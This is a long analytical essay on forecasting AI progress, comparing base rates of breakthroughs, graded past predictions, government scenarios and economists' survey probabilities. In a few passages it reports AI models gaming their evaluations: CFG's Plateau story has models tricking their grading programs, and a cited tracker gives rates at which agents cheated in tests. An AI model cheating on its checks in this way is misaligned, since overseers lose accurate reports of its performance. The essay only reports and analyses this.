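Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. The jump from nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the jump from the 1858 telegraph cable equaled about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. On average, each trend had about one such jump every thousand years, which implies a 1 percent chance of one in any ten years.

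Even that is probably too high for technology in general. The researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* rates the chance of any particular jump as quite low and finds the arguments that AI is an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

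A new method doesn't have to cause a jump, though. AlexNet, the neural network that won over many researchers to deep learning in 2012, did not put image recognition even ten years ahead of its trend. Nor did penicillin put the decline in American syphilis deaths that far ahead of its trend. Some inventions speed up later progress instead. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it.

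Measuring jumps in years also makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. The Eiffel Tower counts as a jump of about 10,000 years because the record for the tallest structure had hardly risen for millennia. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that pace, an invention that suddenly multiplied the length by a thousand would be a jump of about ten doublings, or three years. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate jump, which has to be at least ten years. Its study is therefore good evidence against expecting one invention to bring a century of progress at once, but poor evidence about how often AI researchers find important new methods.

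### A hundred innovations expected by 2000

A list of predictions written in advance avoids one of these problems, because nobody can choose the cases after seeing how they turned out. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn, a founder of scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel of eight experts to grade the predictions.

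Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that each expert rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent passed. The futurist Andy Hines, who had worked with Albright, later graded the list himself and found that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close.

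Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. To check whether they could really have meant such a high figure, Muehlhauser looked at a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted an even bet, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent, so they must have thought each of the hundred "very likely" innovations had a better chance than that. Being right 45 percent of the time is a very poor result for forecasters that confident.

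About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but no other field did better than 50 percent. The economist John Kay points out that extending the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. A single success rate for all technology could therefore be badly wrong for AI, which depends on one of the few fields that kept its pace.

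The four best-rated forecasts extended technologies that already existed in 1967: cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and new uses for lasers. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, which would have needed a breakthrough in biology. But another of the worst was that people would use nuclear explosives, which already existed, for mining and excavation. By 2000 nobody was mining with them. Kay also gives the example of the fully automated department store, which was technically possible but which customers didn't want. These few cases suggest that forecasts based on known methods do better, as long as people want the result.

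The hit rate leaves out inventions that were never on the list. This doesn't matter for a scenario in which an AI bookkeeper learns on the job, because that scenario needs one particular invention that people already expect. But Slopworld, which needs AI to stay mediocre, could also fail because of an invention that nobody has thought of.

### Futurists and their methods

Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded a wider range of forecasters in *Futurist predictions* (2022). Luu picked futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions that were old and precise enough to check. These futurists all did badly. Luu then added some forecasters with better records for comparison.

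| Forecaster | Correct | What the forecasts relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Rapid progress in computers, biotechnology and anything "quantum" |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | Exponential or faster growth in almost every field |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | Existing trends, with less exaggeration |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | 50% | Detailed knowledge of the software industry |
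| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Betting against other people's bold claims |

The scores depend heavily on the grader. Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were accurate. Luu checked a list that an admirer had cited in support of that figure and found that 7 percent were accurate. Scores also depend on how bold the predictions are. Caplan got a perfect score by mostly predicting that nothing dramatic would happen, which is usually correct but doesn't help identify the exceptions.

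Many of the failed forecasts were extrapolations. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the real gain was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, extrapolated the growth in travel speed and population shortly before both trends slowed. A forecast that needs no new method can therefore fail as badly as one that does if the forecaster doesn't know what is driving the trend.

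Gerard O'Neill, a physicist on the list, thought scientists tend to overestimate the chances of major breakthroughs and underestimate "straightforward developments well within the boundaries of existing knowledge". He considered space travel a development of this sort and predicted that many space colonies would exist by about 2010. His theory may still be right, but it didn't help him tell which developments were straightforward.

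Luu warns that the comparison is biased, because the failures came from an independent list and most of the successes from memory. Other reviews of old forecasts have been more favorable. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, looked at predictions by three science fiction writers, mostly for thirty or more years ahead, and judged their record "fine". Isaac Asimov got about half of his right and Robert Heinlein about 35 percent. Fye and colleagues (2013) studied technology forecasts more systematically and found that the forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This is a reason not to assume that every predicted breakthrough will be delayed.

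### Doubts about AI in 2025

Forecasts about AI itself are more relevant, though most are too recent to grade fully. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76 percent of the 475 researchers surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, about two thirds of them worked in universities, so the survey may be a poor guide to opinion inside the leading companies.

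Nothing that happened in 2026 refutes this majority's view, because the question had no date, AGI has no agreed test, and developers have changed their methods as well as scaled them up. But the survey did not imply that AGI was far off, since respondents could expect somebody to find the missing method soon. When researchers do give dates, they revise them a lot. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart.

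The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made more specific predictions in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (2025). He doubted that AI agents would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of that year, as the scenario required. He was largely right. The scenario's writers later judged that AI was by then helping a lot with coding but much less with other parts of research.

Marcus also expected such agents to remain demonstrations "still being debugged" for years, but was soon proved wrong. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year, and the best systems of November 2026 could complete a week's worth of well-specified programming. His warning that agents would keep making foolish mistakes has held up better, since companies still have to check much of the agents' work.

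Marcus put the chance of the whole scenario at practically zero. He supposed that it needed eight independent developments and gave each a 5 percent chance, so the chance of all eight was about 1 in 26 billion. He called the 5 percent generous and assumed independence only for simplicity, but his conclusion depends on both choices. At 50 percent each, the chance of all eight would be 1 in 256, and higher if some made others more likely. His doubt that AGI would arrive within three years can't be checked until 2028.

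titotal's argument from language models' poor results on the USA Mathematical Olympiad fared worst. The model that did best on an easier contest had come last on the olympiad. titotal took this as a sign that developers were training models to pass tests rather than to reason, and thought the same might happen in other fields. After AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad later in 2025, Anthropic reported a perfect score for Claude Opus 5 on the 2026 problems, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

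Research mathematics followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

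One famous proof could be a lucky exception, so a count over a fixed list is better evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The ranking doesn't depend on which problems AI solved, so it avoids the bias of a list of AI's successes.

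These results overturn titotal's evidence but only part of the conclusion. titotal had also written that progress might remain slow in fields without quick feedback and easy ways to check answers. Mathematics has both, so the results don't contradict that claim.

### Optimistic forecasts about AI

People who expected too much from AI have made at least as many mistakes. Marcus recalls promises in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. In 2025, such cars were running in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities, and by late 2026 the forecast was at least nine years late. Waymo's main task was to make its cars' mistakes rarer, not to find one missing invention. Marcus also cites a 2023 promise that within months language models would no longer make things up. They still did when he wrote in 2025.

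AI 2027 is easier to grade because it gives dates and numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the scenario's own writers, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If it continued at that pace, the 32 months from the scenario's publication to its superintelligence in December 2027 would become about 49 (32 ÷ 0.65), ending in mid-2029.

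Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories to get the 65 percent. Weighting every prediction equally would have given 75 percent. One of the largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The AI Futures Project had predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 and found progress "surprisingly slow".

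Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The scenario correctly described agents that were impressive but unreliable, and many companies finding ways to use them anyway. Some of these predictions were easy, as the graders admit, because they were already true when the scenario came out. Others were wrong. For example, the scenario put the leading company's advantage over its rivals at three to nine months, but the graders put it at two months or less.

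The forecasters graded themselves, which is a reason for caution, although they did publish a result that made their scenario look too fast. More importantly, they graded only 2025. The scenario's new methods, including neuralese, are due in March 2027, so the grades so far measure only how well the forecasters extrapolated trends. METR also found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, so 65 percent would have been a poor guide to the pace in 2026.

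Another optimistic forecast, the essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight of the essay's main predictions. It found that three were on track, four were too early to judge, and the prediction that open-source models would fade was clearly wrong.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI by choosing the wrong base rate. In an influential forecast, Ajeya Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, partly based on a study of how little computing power developers needed to match AlexNet. Scott Alexander puts the real figure at 200 percent in a review quoted in a reader's comment on the grading of AI 2027. Over five years, that would be a 243-fold gain (3⁵) instead of a 3.7-fold gain (1.3⁵). Alexander thinks AlexNet was misleading because researchers had already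 found the easy improvements on that task, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve.

The annual State of AI Report, the longest public record of short-range AI forecasts, made 69 predictions for the following year between 2018 and 2025. By its own count, 33 were correct, 13 were partly correct and 23 were wrong. That is a hit rate of 48 percent for one year ahead, close to Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent for thirty-three years ahead. Forecasters who want to be interesting probably choose predictions that could go either way, so the similar rates don't show that distant events are as easy to predict as near ones.

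### New methods or more computing power?

If most of AI's progress came from making the same systems larger, the speed of that progress would tell us little about how often breakthroughs arrive. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how a model's score on a broad test of knowledge depended on its training compute, release date and developer.

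Among the best models, computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. A tenfold increase in computing power multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2. Over the period, techniques that spread to all developers improved performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power would have, while the computing power of the top model itself grew about 5,000-fold. At that rate, a model that answered 20 percent of questions correctly would reach about 33 percent with the better techniques alone and about 82 percent with the extra computing power alone.

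Better techniques mattered much more for small models. The major developers cut the computing power needed for a fixed, modest score by a factor of 50. New methods therefore helped to spread existing abilities by reducing the computing power required, even when they did little to create new ones.

This study can't measure the value of an invention that all the models share, such as the transformer, which leading developers were already using by 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) went back to 2012 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, measured how much computing power each improvement saved, and estimated what the savings would have been at the much larger scale of 2023.

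Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. Switching from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer multiplied efficiency by 352. Better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it learns from multiplied it by 3.7, and everything else they included multiplied it by about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithms improve through long periods of small refinements, separated by rare major changes.

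The transformer's advantage also grew with computing power, from a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 to 352 at the scale of 2023. Gains that look like a steady supply of new ideas may therefore come from one old idea that works better in larger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute grows about 5-fold a year and that algorithms improve 2- to 6-fold a year, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the improvement in algorithms depends on the growth in compute. A shortage of chips would then slow both. It might also keep researchers from noticing an important invention, because its advantage could be too slight to detect in a small experiment.

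These estimates are uncertain because the experiments used tiny models, and a small error in how fast the older networks improve with size would change the result at large scale. Neither study covers reasoning models, the most important new method since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Compute grows 5-fold a year, so that equals only about 17 months of ordinary growth.

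The gain was probably larger in mathematics, where working through a problem step by step helps most. OpenAI released o1, its first full reasoning model, in December 2024, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis less than two years later. In 2023, a scenario that included that proof would have depended on a breakthrough. By early 2025, developers had the new method and mostly needed to refine it and use more computing power.

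### Why mathematics may be a special case

A proof is hard to find, but a computer can check it if it is written in a language like Lean. Developers can therefore let a model try a problem many times and train it on the attempts that succeed. Users can also run the finished model many times and keep only a correct proof.

Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), and a computer can check which proofs are valid. If a government asks the same model how to avoid a recession, and one answer in 1,000 is good, 5,000 attempts will produce about five good plans and 4,995 bad ones, with no quick way for officials to tell which are which. More computing power would help find a proof, but it would only give officials more plans to sort through.

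Marcus accepted in 2025 that artificial training problems had brought considerable gains in mathematics and coding, because developers can write such problems and check the answers. But he argued that nobody can generate reliable examples of what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones, or what a 30 percent tariff would do to the world economy. He added that developers of driverless cars had used artificial data for about a decade without solving their problem.

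There is some evidence that AI's mathematical ability is more than fast search. If models mainly guessed and checked, we might expect them to do best at finding counterexamples, since a single one is enough to disprove a conjecture. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The rest of AI's results required longer arguments, and the ability to construct these could also be useful in law or engineering.

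Even in mathematics, though, a computer can't check everything people want. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding. The same generation of models that proves theorems also still falls short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. For a scenario, we should therefore ask how quickly and easily someone can tell whether the AI has done the job well. Breaking into a hospital's network is like mathematics in this respect, because the criminals know at once whether they have got in, but much of a bookkeeper's work can't be checked so readily.

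### What rate does the record support?

Different ways of counting give very different rates. The first row below uses AI Impacts' average for one technological trend. The next two rows use the innovations that Hobbs and colleagues call transformative, the transformer (2017) and reasoning models (2024). The last row uses *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, which counts four or more changes in the dominant approach to language models in eight years. The final column applies the earlier formula, exp(−rT), with T = 5 years.

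| What counts as a breakthrough | Rate per year | Chance of none in five years |
|---|---|---|
| A large, robust jump in one trend | 0.001 | 99.5% |
| A transformative innovation, counting both from 2017 to 2026 | 2 in 9 years, or 0.22 | 33% |
| The same, leaving out the transformer | 1 in 9 years, or 0.11 | 57% |
| A change in the dominant approach to language models | 4 in 8 years, or 0.5 | 8% |

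The second and third rows differ only in whether they count the invention that opens the period. Choosing a period because it starts with a breakthrough makes breakthroughs look too common, and people naturally start the history of modern AI with the transformer. Because there are only one or two events to count, leaving out the opening invention almost doubles the estimated chance of five years without a breakthrough.

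The last row probably overstates the rate for another reason. Two of its four changes, prompting large models with a few examples and training them on human feedback, changed how people used AI but were not on the scale of the transformer. A forecaster who counts them as breakthroughs should also accept that the next one may be modest.

For major new methods in AI, a rate between one every ten years and one every four or five therefore seems reasonable, though this is very uncertain. The rate for a particular method must be lower. If major inventions came every five years and one in three improved continual learning, the average wait for such an improvement would be fifteen years, and the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 49 percent (1 − exp(−10 ÷ 15)).

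People are selective about which forecasts they remember, as well as which inventions they count. Writers repeat the stories of the sceptic who denied that AI could do olympiad mathematics and the enthusiast who promised driverless cars by 2017 because they are good stories. Few people remember a dull forecast that came true, or a promised invention that people gradually stopped discussing. It is therefore easy to compile a long list of AI breakthroughs that failed to arrive, or an equally long list of things AI did after people said it never would. Lists of predictions made in advance are much better evidence, but there are few of them. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have hardly any settled predictions to test their methods against.

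Forecasters who use a base rate also assume that the future will work like the past. From 1992 to 2025, mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of djbinder's 100 problems, or less than one a year. In the spring of 2026, a forecaster using that rate would have expected at most one solution in the next six months, but there were 32. The rate of inventions in AI could jump in the same way if AI starts to produce them. To do that, AI would have to judge which new ideas are worth an expensive experiment, and Patel now thinks it can learn to do so.

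## How do forecasters and governments weigh the two kinds of scenario?

Governments often avoid estimating how likely the next breakthrough is because there have been so few to base an estimate on. They publish sets of scenarios without probabilities and ask officials to prepare for all of them. Some forecasters instead ask experts to estimate probabilities. Neither group usually sorts scenarios by whether they need a breakthrough, but both have to decide how much attention to give a future in which AI stays roughly as it is.

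### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD's February 2026 working paper describes four scenarios for AI in 2030: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues developed them by reviewing research, interviewing nine specialists, mostly in computer science and robotics, and asking a wider group of experts to comment on drafts. They rated AI on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. By 2030, these scores are unchanged in Progress Stalls and rise to 5 in Progress Accelerates, except for the two physical abilities, which reach 4.

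Hobbs and colleagues also extended METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete half the time.

| Scenario | What happens to task length | Software task in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | It doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
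| Progress Continues | It keeps doubling at the same rate | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 percent faster than the last | More than a month | Falling cost of DNA sequencing |

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best AI of 2030 can do short, clearly described tasks, but it still makes things up and needs people to supply background and check its work. Companies keep building products with it and more people use it, even though the technology has stalled. This could happen because larger models stop bringing gains, or because training in step-by-step reasoning doesn't help much outside mathematics and coding. Investors could also lose interest, or governments could restrict development.

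Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster at about 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. Researchers have suggested possible limits for AI, such as a shortage of training text, but they have not established any of them as firmly as the one on aircraft speed, which weakens the comparison.

In one variation on the stall scenario, developers train existing language models to monitor their own work better, which makes the models acceptably reliable at simple computer tasks. People could therefore get considerably more use out of AI even if its general capabilities didn't advance.

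Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible because the evidence is not strong enough to rule any of them out, which is a low bar. The experts they asked expected outcomes within the range covered by Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Some considered a halt plausible but did not predict it.

### How the British government chose its scenarios

We can't judge likelihood by counting how many scenarios of each kind a government publishes, because officials choose them partly for variety. For its first set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science identified five major uncertainties about AI, including its capabilities and its safety. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible and incoherent ones until 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 set follows the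 same method, with job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

The experts chose the scenarios to be useful as a set, much as a medical school might teach a rare disease because doctors would otherwise miss it. Two of the five scenarios in the 2026 set involve slower progress, but that doesn't mean slower progress has a 40 percent chance.

In both the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt it widely and job losses are limited to certain sectors and roles. In Open Frontier, adoption is significant, many more people lose their jobs, and security measures fail to contain many of the harms. AI's abilities are much the same in both scenarios, so the differences come from who has access to it and how people use it.

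Neither scenario includes a complete halt in AI progress. The Government Office for Science expects capabilities to keep increasing, and thinks developers would find new ways to build AI into products even after a sharp slowdown.

The scenarios also leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test policies against them. The omission makes them unreliable as forecasts, since ministers would probably respond if many people lost their jobs.

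The Government Office for Science argues that planners face deep uncertainty about AI, which they cannot resolve by calculating probabilities. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but planners still have to set priorities. A minister who can fund only one programme may have to choose between protecting hospitals from today's hackers and preparing for Take-Off, the scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That choice implies some view of how likely each scenario is.

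### CFG's Plateau

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, argues in *The future of AI* that existing capabilities are already enough to transform society, so "there is no business-as-usual scenario". It says that even if AI stopped improving, its spread could change the nature of work and reshape cultural institutions. CFG calls futures without disruption "unlikely" but gives no figures.

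CFG's own slow-progress scenario, Plateau, gives this claim little support. In the story, developers run short of good text for training, and artificial data proves costly and ineffective. They then train models on tasks a computer can grade, but the models learn to trick the grading programs. Investment dries up. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with a new training method and five times as much computing power as any public model has used. The story then has two possible endings.

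In "A bright winter", the attempt brings only modest gains and AI shares crash. By 2029, AI helps doctors with diagnoses and tens of millions of people use digital companions, but society increasingly sees AI as just another tool. Cybercrime has risen, though large companies and essential services have good defences. Many people would consider this scenario business as usual.

"Decentralised mayhem" is far more disruptive. Automated hackers overwhelm shops, delivery networks and town governments, and people lose trust in digital news. But this ending begins when FrontierAI's attempt succeeds. A rival then releases a similar model that anyone can download, and a group of researchers removes its safeguards. The worst events in Plateau therefore follow from a technical advance that ends the plateau. CFG may still be right about existing capabilities, but the scenario in which criminals attack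 hospitals with models already on sale illustrates the claim better.

### The stalled scenarios in December 2026

When the OECD published its Progress Stalls scenario, AI had already passed the scenario's four-hour limit on task length. Sarma and colleagues note that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 was nearly five hours. By November 2026, AI had nearly reached the level that the OECD's Progress Slows scenario gives for mid-2030.

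The OECD paper appears to count a "day" as 24 hours, so the "2 days" in Progress Slows would mean about 48 hours of human work. Four hours is double the starting level, so the paper's extrapolation begins at about two hours in late 2025. Doubling every seven months gives eight doublings by mid-2030, or 2 × 2⁸ = 512 hours. That is about 21 days of 24 hours, close to the paper's 24 days for Progress Continues, but 64 working days of eight hours. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a work week, or 40 hours.

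AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. The Progress Stalls scenario allows for AI that can solve problems that would take an expert three hours, but AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis.

AI has therefore not stalled at its 2025 level in software or mathematics. It could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues allowed for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. But a plateau that started now would leave far more capable systems than Progress Stalls describes, so existing AI could have larger effects. Progress Stalls may still prove right about continual learning and physical work.

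CFG was wrong about the timing too. In Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026 and companies cannot raise the money to train ever-larger models. Progress has instead sped up, at least at Anthropic, and investment has continued. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

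The story's account of how models behave has held up better. The security company Gray Swan reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) that, when tested as agents, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. CFG was right that cheating would be a problem, but it has not stopped progress.

The Government Office for Science compares AI with people rather than describing individual models, because details about models would soon be out of date. This should keep its scenarios usable for longer, but it also makes them harder to prove wrong before 2030.

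### What do economists expect?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected the probabilities that governments leave out. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

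They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent.

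An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but the ability did not have to be in use yet. The table gives each group's average probabilities. AI experts also thought the rapid scenario was the least likely of the three.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

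The scenarios specify how capable AI becomes, not how developers get there, so the economists' 14 percent is not an estimate of the chance of a breakthrough. Rapid progress might come from larger versions of today's models, as Amodei expects, or from a new design, as LeCun expects. The slow scenario isn't quite an existing-capability scenario either, because it includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes.

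Karger and colleagues then asked what would happen to the American economy, overall and in each scenario. The table gives the economists' median answers. Labour participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62 percent in February 2026.

| Outcome | Overall forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
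| Labour participation, start of 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| Labour participation, start of 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 24.2% |

The economists expected much wider use of AI even if it improved slowly. In 2024, generative AI assisted with only about 3 percent of working hours.

The economists expected rapid progress to bring large changes, but not unprecedented ones, mainly because new technologies spread slowly. In that scenario, they forecast economic growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, somewhat below the average during the boom after the Second World War. AI experts forecast 5.3 percent. No group's median came close to the 30 percent a year that some writers have discussed.

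In the economists' median forecasts, labour force participation in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress. Among about 270 million American adults, that would mean roughly 11 million fewer people in the labour force, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. When they combined the economists' full ranges, they found about a one in seven chance that rapid progress would push participation below 45 percent by 2050.

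### Do experts disagree about AI or about its effects?

The economists' overall growth forecast is close to the average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by probability. They expected 2.6 percent growth in the moderate scenario, so the calculation is:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

If the forecasters tripled the probability of rapid progress to 42 percent and reduced the other two probabilities in proportion, their average growth forecast would rise only to about 2.7 percent. To forecast much higher growth, they would have to raise their estimate of how much capable AI speeds it up.

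Forecasters' overall growth forecasts can differ more when they disagree about growth in each scenario than when they disagree about how likely the scenarios are. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect 2 percent growth without rapid progress and 3.3 percent with it, but Anna gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and Ben gives it 30 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.13 and 2.39 percent, about a quarter of a point apart. Suppose instead that both give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, but Anna expects 1.5 percent growth without it and 2.5 percent with it, while Ben expects 2.5 and 4.5 percent. Their overall forecasts are then 1.64 and 2.78 percent, more than a point apart.

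To measure the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts into a single distribution and calculated its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They then divided the variance into four parts. The results for growth in 2025–2029 were:

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
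| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects contributes about 50 times as much to the variance as disagreement about its pace. The economists' own uncertainty is larger still. Cunningham (2025) had argued instead that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about the economics.

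These figures probably overstate the contrast. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid-progress scenario, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation counts part of their disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy.

This is unlikely to reverse the result for growth before 2030. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability between about 17 and 60 percent. Raising that probability from 17 to 60 percent, and lowering the moderate scenario's by the same amount, changes expected growth by about a quarter of a point (a 0.43 shift in probability × a 0.6-point difference in growth). The middle half of their overall growth forecasts spanned a full point, from 2 to 3 percent.

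The results for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios specify only what AI can do in 2030. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7 percent of the variance in participation forecasts for 2050, but two economists who imagine the same AI in 2030 may have very different ideas of how it will improve over the next twenty years.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but their final results include only 121, and the sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations about AI. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn the forecasts towards past values.

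Even so, the result weakens the case for ranking scenarios by their technical requirements. Uncertainty about how AI would affect the economy caused much more of the variation in the economists' forecasts than uncertainty about whether AI would improve. A scenario that needs only existing capabilities removes only the uncertainty about improvement.

All these forecasts predate the second half of 2026. The economists answered before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis or completed week-long software tasks, and they might now give rapid progress a probability above 14 percent. But even the moderate scenario has not yet arrived, because it requires AI to do almost all five-day software jobs as reliably as a person, and METR's figure is for a 50 percent success rate.

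A separate panel in February 2026 already considered rapid progress more likely, yet its economic forecasts were much the same. This fits the finding that opinions about AI's pace have little influence on forecasts of its effects. We don't know whether that would still be true after the far more dramatic advances later in the year.

### Every task or every occupation?

Forecasts of AI's abilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. For example, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour.

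Sarma and colleagues partly attribute the 69-year gap to deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both questions. Labour counted as fully automated once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, even if no firm used them.

On these definitions the two medians are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Full automation of labour must therefore be at least as likely by any given date as machines that can do every task, but the researchers' answers imply that it is less likely. Perhaps "occupation" made them think of everything a surgeon or a teacher does, while "task" suggested something smaller.

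Sarma and colleagues report that other changes in wording can move the estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The estimates are also unstable over time. The median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between surveys only a year apart.

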